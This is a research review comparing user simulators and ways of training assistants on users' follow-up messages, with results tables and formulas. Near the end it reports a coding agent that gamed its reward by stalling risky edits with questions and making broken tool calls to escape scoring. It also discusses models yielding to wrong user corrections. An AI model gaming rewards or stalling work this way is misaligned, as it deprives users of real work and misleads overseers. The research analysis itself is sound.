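*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* examines when simulated users complain. Its simulators write a private assessment of the assistant's reply before each message. The assessment includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the user will criticise, praise or do neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the training examples by inferring what users had thought from their WildChat conversations. It labelled 14% of their follow-up messages as criticism and 1% as praise.

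The researchers then gave each simulator real conversations, cut off partway through, and checked whether it criticised the assistant where the real user had. They scored this with F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary criticism. Because they deliberately included many complaints, a simulator that criticised every reply would score about 53. Wording similarity compares statistics such as vocabulary and sentence structure, with 1 as a perfect match.

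| Simulator | Criticises when people do | Wording similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 67.1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 74.4 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned with private assessments | 73.0 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning improved the smaller model's wording and timing, but the prompted Gemini model had the best timing, despite its less human wording. Private assessments improved the 12-billion-parameter model's wording but slightly worsened its timing, because they made it less likely to criticise. Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact, because Gemini also decided which real messages were criticism and judged the simulators' messages. It may have applied the same standard for when a complaint is due in all three roles. Human labels on a sample of the same messages would show how much this matters.

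Other projects also model the user's state of mind. *HumanLM* (2026) rewards a simulator for matching a person's beliefs, goals and emotions instead of their exact words. Its released version produced valid conversations only 0.2% of the time in Gul and colleagues' test, but that version specialises in opinions, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method would work for chats. *TRACER* (2026) has the simulator write a rationale and a score for the user's intent before each reply, then uses reinforcement learning to make the whole conversation more like a real one. *MIMESIS* (2026) combines human conversations with reinforcement learning to build a simulator for training agents.

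UserLM, UserLM-2.0 and the simulators with private assessments all learned from WildChat, where people wait for the reply before they write again. Their training data included no examples of a user stopping an agent halfway through a job or opening a file to check the agent's work. Gul and colleagues point to SWE-chat as a possible source of such examples, though they also consider the shortage of varied data from agent sessions a major obstacle.

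## Whether the source of user messages changes the trained assistant

In the most direct test of whether the source of user messages changes an assistant, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results.

### One assistant, four simulated users

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary instruction tuning. All four simulated users came from a larger model in the same family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

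- **Role-play:** a prompted model writes every user message.
- **Role-play with a real opening:** the first message comes from the WildChat user, and the prompted model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** the same, but with a random persona, such as someone who writes only a few words or makes a typo in about one word in five.
- **Fine-tuned:** the opening is real, and the follow-up messages come from a model fine-tuned on people's WildChat messages, much like UserLM.

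Even the ordinary role-play prompt tells the model to make little effort and occasionally get things wrong.

A conversation has at most five user messages. When it ends, two judge models each rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the assistant hold five conversations for each task and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_5$:

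$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}$$

Training makes the assistant's replies more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. All five conversations use the same persona, because otherwise a reply could score lower just because the user was more difficult.

This reward scores the conversation as a whole, with no separate score for how the assistant handles corrections. If the assistant misreads "no, the other one" and the conversation goes badly, the low score counts against all its replies, including the good ones.

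Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues did only one run for each pairing of assistant and simulator, so their margins of error don't include variation between runs. They repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which gives a partial check.

### What people preferred

The participants, recruited through Prolific, each worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five rounds, they wrote a message, saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the reply they preferred and explained their choice. The conversation then continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, and ties counted as half a win.

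| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People could detect an improvement in the assistant after training with the fine-tuned user, but not after the same training with the role-playing user. The improvement was modest, since people still chose the starting assistant in about four out of ten comparisons.

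The study provides little evidence about corrections. Participants praised the better assistant for writing that felt personal and natural, and marked it down when a task called for brevity or a strict format. They also had less need to correct a misunderstanding, because they could pick the other reply. They took a median of 78 seconds to compose each message, so many of their messages were probably more considered than a quick correction such as "no, the other one".

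The role-playing user in this study also wrote its own opening messages, so the comparison can't show whether the openings or the follow-ups made the difference.

### Results on WildBench

The WildBench results cover all four simulators. The benchmark consists of 1,024 real WildChat conversations, each cut off just before the final reply. The assistant writes that reply, and judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. For example, one requirement is that the reply acknowledge that the user disliked every TV show suggested except the one about Martian Manhunter. Suh and colleagues used three judge models that were not used in training, so an assistant couldn't score well just by having learned to satisfy the training judges.

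| Simulated user in training | Requirements met, 3B assistant | Requirements met, 1.5B assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 37.8% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 42.9% |

The order is the same for both assistants. For the larger one, using a real opening message scored 3.0 points higher than plain role-play, and writing the follow-ups with a fine-tuned model instead of a prompted one added another 4.9.

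Suh and colleagues count personas among the methods that help, but the evidence is weak. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them in 51.0% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Telling some simulated users to be curt or make typos had no clear effect, at least on this benchmark.

The benefit of the fine-tuned user over plain role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing games (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that those tasks depend more on problem-solving than on handling the user. The coding result matters because the most detailed records of people correcting agents come from coding. However, WildBench tests a single reply in a chat, which is very different from a long session with an agent that edits files.

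The fine-tuned user also did not significantly improve the assistant's ability to follow explicit limits on length and format. Real corrections often concern these limits, as when a user replies "SHORTER".

WildBench may somewhat favour the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user simulator, because the benchmark's test conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. This is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, since people also preferred that assistant on new writing tasks.

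### The same opening, different follow-ups

The most informative comparison for corrections is between the fine-tuned user and role-play with a real opening, because both begin with the same human message and differ only in what follows. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 60.0% of these comparisons (±2.7 points), and the smaller assistant won 59.3%. The source of the follow-ups therefore seems to matter.

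Corrections are only one kind of follow-up, though. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 14% of people's WildChat follow-ups counted as criticism. If the fine-tuned user behaves similarly, most of its messages are new questions, added details or changes of topic, any of which could have produced the better assistant.

The fine-tuned user usually ends a conversation when the real person did, but the role-playing users almost never end one. Training conversations with the role-playing users must therefore often have run to the five-message limit, spreading one reward over more replies and including exchanges that a real user would have skipped.

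Suh and colleagues compared several measures of each user simulator's realism with the quality of the assistants trained on it. Simulators that matched people's message lengths, meaning and stopping times tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's word lengths or capitalisation made no visible difference. The comparison can't identify which trait was responsible, because it covered so few simulators and several traits varied together.

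To test the effect of corrections alone, researchers could keep the fine-tuned user's other messages and have a model rewrite only the corrections in tidy prose, with the same facts at the same points in the conversation. They could then train one assistant on each version and test both on corrections that people wrote.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. They gave it real WildChat conversations up to some user message, had it write the next reply and rewarded that reply using the same judges. This assistant beat the one trained on role-play with a real opening 57.3% of the time and tied with the one trained on the fine-tuned user (49.3%). Because people wrote all the user messages in this training, the result makes it less likely that the fine-tuned user helped through some quirk of its own. But WildBench has exactly the same format as this training, which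 gave the method an advantage.

### Unfamiliar users and longer conversations

An assistant might get high rewards by learning to satisfy one simulated user. To check, Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulated user, and with a second fine-tuned user that none of them had trained with. That user was fine-tuned on later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The scores are ratings from 0 to 100 by the judges used in training. They are comparable only within a row, because some users are easier to satisfy than others.

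| User in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-play | With a real opening | With personas | With fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

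The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest in every row. It led by a point or less with role-playing test users, but by 6.0 points with the unfamiliar fine-tuned user. Testing an assistant only with the kind of user it trained on can therefore overstate how well it performs.

Suh and colleagues go too far in saying that the other assistants fail to generalise, since even training with plain role-play raised the score with the fine-tuned user from 60.9 to 72.9. Yet people had no preference between that assistant and the starting one. The judges may have rewarded qualities that people didn't value, or the improvement may not have extended to the writing tasks in the study. People may not notice a difference of a few points on this scale.

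Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the one trained on role-play with a real opening at different conversation lengths. The benefit of training with the fine-tuned user grew in longer conversations when that user was also the test user. Both assistants did worse as these conversations got longer, but the role-play-trained assistant's score fell faster. When the role-player was the test user, the difference between the assistants stayed about the same at every length.

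Compounding errors would produce this pattern. However, the scores for each length come from different conversations. Satisfied users stop early, so the longer conversations probably include more of the difficult tasks, and the remaining tasks may differ between assistants. Continuing all the conversations from the same points would separate the effect of length from this selection. In the human study, the win rate also tended to rise from one round to the next, but the confidence intervals for individual rounds were wide.

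### Whether larger simulators help

Suh and colleagues conclude that larger user simulators produce better assistants only when the simulators are fine-tuned on human messages. There is good evidence that size helps when simulators are fine-tuned. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench's requirements, and the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator 56.8% of the time.

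The evidence for the role-playing half is weaker. The role-playing user with personas originally ran on Qwen2.5-14B, and the assistant trained with it met 57.7% of the requirements. The figure was 57.5% when the user ran on Qwen3-14B and 59.2% when it ran on Qwen3-32B. Neither newer model was significantly better than the original. But the two Qwen3 models are the only pair that differ in size and not in generation, and the larger one won 53.3% of comparisons with the smaller, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. So size may help role-playing users slightly too.

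Fine-tuning still appears to matter more than size. The assistant trained with the smallest fine-tuned user beat the starting assistant 67.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the one trained with the largest role-playing user.

### Two later comparisons

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* includes a similar experiment from October 2026 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. Every conversation began with a real message, and the same judge model scored the replies. The assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing user and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned simulator produced the better assistant, but their difference was 5.1 points for an assistant of the same size, compared with 0.8 points here. Repeated tests of a single trained model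 also varied by about 0.8 points.

The later experiment limited how much the two user simulators could differ. Each wrote at most two follow-ups instead of four, and both had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. The judge rated each reply separately rather than the conversation as a whole. In this setup, the choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of simulator. When a 3-billion-parameter judge replaced the 14-billion-parameter one, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator met only 32.5% of the requirements.

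*MIMESIS* compares agents trained with the same reinforcement learning method but different simulated users. Across eight environments, agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.10 on average, and those trained with the MIMESIS simulator scored 29.54. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine test users, none of which was used in training.

All nine of those users were models, so it is unknown whether people would notice the improvement. Besides training MIMESIS on human conversations, its developers rewarded it for acting out 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to answer a clarifying question. An agent might benefit from training with difficult users whether or not their messages sound human.

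### Swapping instructions in supervised training

In supervised training, the simplest experiment keeps the same model writing the answers and changes who writes the instructions. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025). They took people's opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, had Llama-3.1-405B or Gemma-2-27B write new answers, and compared the resulting datasets with Magpie datasets, in which a model also writes the instructions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-question conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

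| Model that wrote the answers | Number of examples | Model-written instructions | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Selection may explain part of the difference that Ma and colleagues attribute to the human instructions alone. To match the number of examples, they kept the human instructions whose answers a judge model had rated highest. In the first row, that was about the top ninth of a pool of 453,000.

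People and models ask for different things, so the datasets also differ in their tasks. Having a model reword the human instructions while keeping the original answers would test the effect of phrasing alone. The closest existing evidence comes from Alajrami and colleagues' work on damaged instructions, where changing only the wording usually had small effects.

The human data in this comparison contains no follow-ups, which may have mattered for one model. When Ma and colleagues trained OLMo-2-13B, it scored higher overall with a Magpie dataset that included model-written follow-ups (6.85) than with the human instructions (6.49). With the human instructions, it scored higher on the first question (7.50 compared with 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 compared with 6.50). Ma and colleagues consider the first-question result sufficient to support human instructions, but the second question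 is more relevant to corrections. The other three models did better with the human instructions on the second question too, even without follow-ups.

Removing a data source gives less direct evidence than swapping it for another. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, removing the WildChat conversations from the supervised data slightly lowered most scores. Removing the model-written, persona-based data lowered scores in maths, coding and instruction-following. Each source helped with different skills, so these results don't show which source would be better for the same task.

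The preference training results in *Tulu 3* were similarly inconclusive. Adding WildChat prompts to one mixture raised the average score from 61.83 to 62.27, and then adding model-written persona prompts lowered it to 61.99. These changes are small, given that changing only the random seed in the supervised stage moved the average of a model of the same size by up to 0.3 points.

### Results that favour synthetic messages

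*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) compared models trained on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: the researchers' own model-written prompts, the UltraFeedback dataset, and the Self-Instruct method. The researchers' own prompts produced the best models. They credit the variety of these prompts, which they got by giving the generator randomly chosen keywords.

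Some of the UltraFeedback prompts come from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two datasets with model-written instructions, although the paper describes the prompts as manually collected. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that variety helps than that synthetic prompts are better than human ones.

Training on synthetic follow-ups can also be better than training on hardly any follow-ups. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) added conversations with several user messages to the training of Olmo 3 7B. A model wrote the user messages that came before a real prompt, as in part of Olmo 3's own preference data. To measure the effect, they compared a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request sent alone. A score of 50% means that the two answers are equally good on average.

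| Training | Score against its own single-message answer | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, original | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Supervised, with 10,000 added conversations | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference, single-message data only | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference, with 10,000 added conversations | 41.2% | 81.5 | 68.3 |

The added conversations made the model much better at answering late in a conversation. In supervised training, the model also lost about five points on both IFEval and MMLU. Preference training largely avoided this loss, so Graf and colleagues recommend adding the conversations at that stage or using a stronger model to generate them.

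They also tried conversations in which a model played the user and responded to the assistant's replies, sometimes by amending an earlier instruction. These amendments are closer to real corrections, but replacing some of the other conversations with this kind gave slightly worse results in supervised training (41.9%).

None of these versions used human follow-ups, so the experiment can't show whether human or synthetic messages train a better assistant. The test's user messages are also synthetic, and each makes sense on its own, so a model could answer the last one perfectly without reading anything before it. The score therefore measures how much an earlier conversation distracts the model. It doesn't measure how well the model uses that conversation, which a correction such as "no, the other one" requires.

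## Learning from users' follow-up messages

When a user writes "no, the other one", the message is both a new instruction and evidence that the last reply was wrong. Ordinary instruction tuning uses only the instruction, but several research groups also train the assistant on what real users' reactions reveal about its earlier replies.

### Sorting replies by the user's reaction

The simplest method sorts logged replies by how users responded to them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on 8,448 LMSYS replies that had apparently drawn praise. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the tuned 7-billion-parameter model to its untuned version in 78% of comparisons. But the untuned version had not been trained to chat, so almost any chat data would have helped. When the model was tuned on the same number of randomly chosen LMSYS replies instead, it was preferred to the untuned version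 in 75% of comparisons. With two other judge models, the advantage of praised replies over random ones was four and six percentage points.

Training on replies that users had complained about added little more. The researchers continued training with KTO, a method that makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely without needing two replies to the same message. For the bad replies, they used ones that users had called wrong. The three judges' figures rose by another one to four points.

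### Preference pairs from complaints

Labelling a reply as bad leaves out what the user wanted instead. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep that information by having GPT-4 search WildChat for messages that showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine signs of each. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to prefer, such as concise, direct answers.

Each training example starts with the conversation up to the reply that drew the reaction. When that reaction was a complaint, the original reply becomes the rejected one, and GPT-4 writes a preferred one with the summary as an extra instruction. This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the model being trained writes both replies but is given the summary for only one of them.

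The table compares models trained on these pairs with models trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the better reply without using any user's reaction. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 single-turn requests.

| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4 replies | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 replies | WildFeedback, own replies | UltraFeedback, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
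| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms UltraFeedback is slightly too strong. The two datasets also contain different requests, so the advantage may come from what WildChat users ask for and not from their complaints.

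The smaller models had trouble acting on the summaries. Before filtering, only about half of their "preferred" replies matched the user's preferences better than the rejected ones, compared with over 70% of GPT-4's. Shi and colleagues discarded the pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

The training prompt ends before the complaint, so a model trained on these pairs learns to give a better reply to the user's original message.

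### Where users' feedback helped and where it hurt

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first reply and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests. A control used random conversations. These are the results with 20,000 WildChat conversations per version:

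| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint used in the answer | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer, more detailed requests. Vicuna even ended up below its starting score. With LMSYS data, the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

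The way the training examples are built may explain this. Suppose someone asks for a plot, gets one, and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The improved answer has a labelled axis, but the training example pairs it with the original request, which didn't mention labels. A model trained on many such pairs learns to add things users haven't asked for. Those additions may be welcome when a request is vague, but WildBench users have often said exactly what they want. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

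Scores from a reward model (a model that rates replies) support the same conclusion. In the LMSYS data, the answer that used the complaint outscored the one written from scratch only 19% of the time when the model rated them against the original request alone. When it rated them against both the request and the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, so even then using the complaint didn't produce a better answer on average.

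They also repeated the simpler approach of rewarding praised replies and penalising criticised ones. It improved Mistral's WildBench score when the data came from WildChat, but lowered Vicuna's with both datasets. Errors in detecting feedback probably added to the noise.

### Rewriting and filtering

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success with a similar idea in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had Llama-3.1-8B revise its own unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up message, then trained it to make the revision more likely and the original less likely. They also gave the model a short description of the user, based on the user's earlier conversations.

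OpenAI's o3 judged whether users in held-out WildChat conversations would prefer Llama's reply or ChatGPT's original one. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

Most of this gain didn't depend on what the users had written. In a control, the model wrote new replies without seeing the old ones or the feedback, and it reached 46.3%, which accounts for about 14 of the 19.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the two versions were almost equal (35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without).

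Most of the gain in Jin and colleagues' study depended on filtering. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, and removed low-quality examples. Training raised scores by 23.4 points on the WildChat test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with these filters, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. Liu and colleagues didn't filter in this way, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The reward-model filter also changes what the model learns, because training uses a user's correction only when the revision scores at least as high as the original.

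To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit them. The users were therefore complaining about replies that aren't in this dataset, the same mismatch as in Olmo 3's version of WildChat.

Another method works without a complaint from the user. The model writes 64 replies to a request, a reward model scores them using a description of the user, and the model is trained to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. This method did about as well on the WildChat test (51.3%) and far better on AlpacaEval 2 (77.9%), though training with a reward model that had no information about the user reached 77.0% there.

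### Self-distillation from a follow-up

A rewritten reply differs from the original in many places, and only some of the changes have anything to do with the complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. Their method relies on the fact that a model often knows what it should have written once it has seen the user's next message. It works like this:

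1. The assistant replies to the conversation so far.
2. The user writes a follow-up.
3. The method adds the follow-up to the original prompt, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer.
4. The same model goes through its original reply token by token and computes how likely each token is under this new prompt. It doesn't write anything new.
5. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability went up and less likely if it went down. The follow-up isn't in the prompt for this step, so the model has to learn to do better without it.

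For the $i$-th token of the reply, the advantage is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid h, m, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid h, y_{<i})}$$

where $h$ is the conversation before the reply, $m$ the follow-up, and $y_{<i}$ the part of the reply before that token. Using a copy of a model as its own teacher in this way is called self-distillation.

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user then complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the word "water" had a probability of 0.20 in the original context and 0.02 once the complaint is in the prompt (these numbers are invented). Its advantage is

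$$\log \frac{0.02}{0.20} = -2.30$$

so training makes it less likely. If "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.90, it gets +0.41. A single score for the whole reply would have penalised the correct "YES" along with the unwanted words after it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises the user's hidden satisfaction with the reply. They assume that the model, given the follow-up in its prompt, acts as a Bayesian reasoner, which would favour replies that make the follow-up likely. This works when the follow-up is praise, but a long-winded reply makes a complaint such as "I said YES or NO only" likely, so a true Bayesian reasoner would favour that reply. In practice, the method depends on the model using the complaint as advice.

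### Results on four models

The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the logged replies, so the four models were rescoring text from other models. The table shows scores before and after training. Arena-Hard's hard prompts are mostly maths and coding problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
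|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised training only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, with preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts. Its large gain may be partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose the learning rate with this model and reused it for the others. Most of the remaining gains are small, and the benchmark tables don't include margins of error.

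Ordinary supervised training on the logged replies lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying them can't explain the improvement.

Even when trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, though it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. The method may still work on such data partly because unrelated follow-ups hardly change the probabilities. In one example, the user asked "What is 27*4?" after the assistant had drafted an email, and the advantages were close to zero throughout.

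### Which corrections it can use

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can already interpret the follow-up. If the model misreads a correction, its second set of probabilities will be wrong or the same as the first. The method therefore mostly teaches a model to need fewer corrections, and does little to help it understand the ones it misreads. The benchmarks are suited to measuring this, since they mainly test how well a model answers a request the first time.

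"No, the other one" is an especially hard case because the prompt for rescoring contains the request and the follow-up, but not the reply between them. When the model reaches the point in the reply where the assistant opened the 2025 budget, it has read "the other one" but not yet which file the assistant picked. "I said YES or NO only" works so well as an example because it makes sense without the reply.

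It is also unclear what the model should learn from such a correction. Nothing in "Open the budget file" pointed to 2026, so making 2026 more likely would teach the model a guess that happened to suit one user. A better lesson might be to ask which file the user means.

Repeated corrections are an exception. If the model misreads "no, the other one" and the user adds "the 2026 one", the model rescores its reply to the first correction. It could learn from the clearer second message how to interpret the terse one. Logs should contain many such cases, because users often rephrase a request that failed. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't report separate results for them. Training on these cases alone and testing on new terse corrections would show whether self-distillation can improve how a model interprets corrections as well as its first answers.

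The form of the feedback also affects how well a model learns from it. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with two kinds of feedback from a larger one. The small model's average accuracy reached 30.6% with a complete reference solution, and 35.8% with a critique that repeated its correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty ones. The reference solution made even correct steps look unlikely, because it phrased them differently. By the same logic, a model may learn less from a user who pastes in a whole rewritten paragraph than from one who points to the bad sentence.

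The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best score during training, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Their critique leaves out the faulty step because models tend to copy text in their prompt. Adding the assistant's wrong reply for context could likewise raise the probability the model assigns to the mistake.

### Turning corrections into hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge model between the correction and the training. The judge reads the assistant's action and what came next, which may be a user's message or a tool's output, and scores the action as good, bad or neutral. If the follow-up contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The assistant then rescores its reply with the hint in the prompt.

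A hint could solve the problem of the missing reply. The judge has access to what the assistant did, so it could turn "no, the other one" into "open the 2026 budget". But it still has to interpret the correction, and in the main experiment the judge was the same 4-billion-parameter model as the assistant.

Bad hints can make training unstable, so Wang and colleagues pick the hint that changes the model's most likely next words the least. They also cap the size of each token's log-ratio at 1, so the −2.30 in the earlier example would become −1.

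The system was tested on three simulated users (a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher), who each had a preference they didn't mention at the start. The table shows how many sessions it took before the assistant's first reply met the preference three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
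| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored memories, no training (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints helped when added to scores, but learning from hints alone was slow, perhaps because many messages contain no usable correction. With a separate model for each user, the full method was no faster than storing notes about the user. In a test with a larger assistant, choosing hints at random removed their benefit (16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 for scores alone).

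The preferences were also much simpler than most real ones. The teaching assistant, for example, rejected any reply shorter than 100 tokens. A model can learn such a rule from a few complaints without getting better at understanding complaints in general.

Other projects generate the user's reaction as well. *MIMESIS* turns a simulated user's thoughts and next message into a coaching note, and the agent rescores its response with the note in the prompt. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses its simulators' private ratings of the assistant as a reward. These methods can produce as much feedback as developers want, but how realistic the feedback is depends on the simulator.

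### Training on live users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person directing an agent is harder to simulate than the computer the agent runs on. Their system collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from a version almost identical to the one in training.

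In a comparison on live traffic, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. This is direct evidence that real reactions can improve a product, although the post gives no margins of error. Like the other methods, this one aims to reduce complaints.

An agent can also avoid complaints without doing better work. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. They had also been throwing out examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. The team now counts those calls as failures.

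### When the user is wrong

So far, every method has treated a complaint as a sign that the reply was bad. That is nearly always right for some corrections, such as "no, the other one", because the user knows which file they meant. But a user who says that a sum is wrong, or that a function doesn't exist, may be mistaken, and if so, an assistant that gives in makes the answer worse.

Chat logs contain some feedback that developers would not want a model to follow. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on WildChat follow-ups, found that some users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found that some users in LMSYS praised replies that broke the model's safety rules.

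Even honest objections become less reliable as models improve. Suppose the assistant is right with probability $a$, and users object to a share $d$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. Then

$$P(\text{assistant wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{(1-a)\,d}{(1-a)\,d + a f}$$

Hypothetically, users might object to 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, 84% of the objections are justified. If it is right 95% of the time, only 39% are. A model trained on complaints about GPT-3.5 could therefore learn to accept objections too often if it makes fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did.

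Self-distillation can strengthen a model's tendency to accept wrong corrections. For example, a user might reply to "7 × 8 is 56" with "no, it's 54". If the model still gives "56" a high probability with that message in its prompt, training changes little. If the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.49, the right answer gets an advantage of −0.69. The prompt also includes an instruction to let the message guide the answer, which probably makes such a drop more likely.

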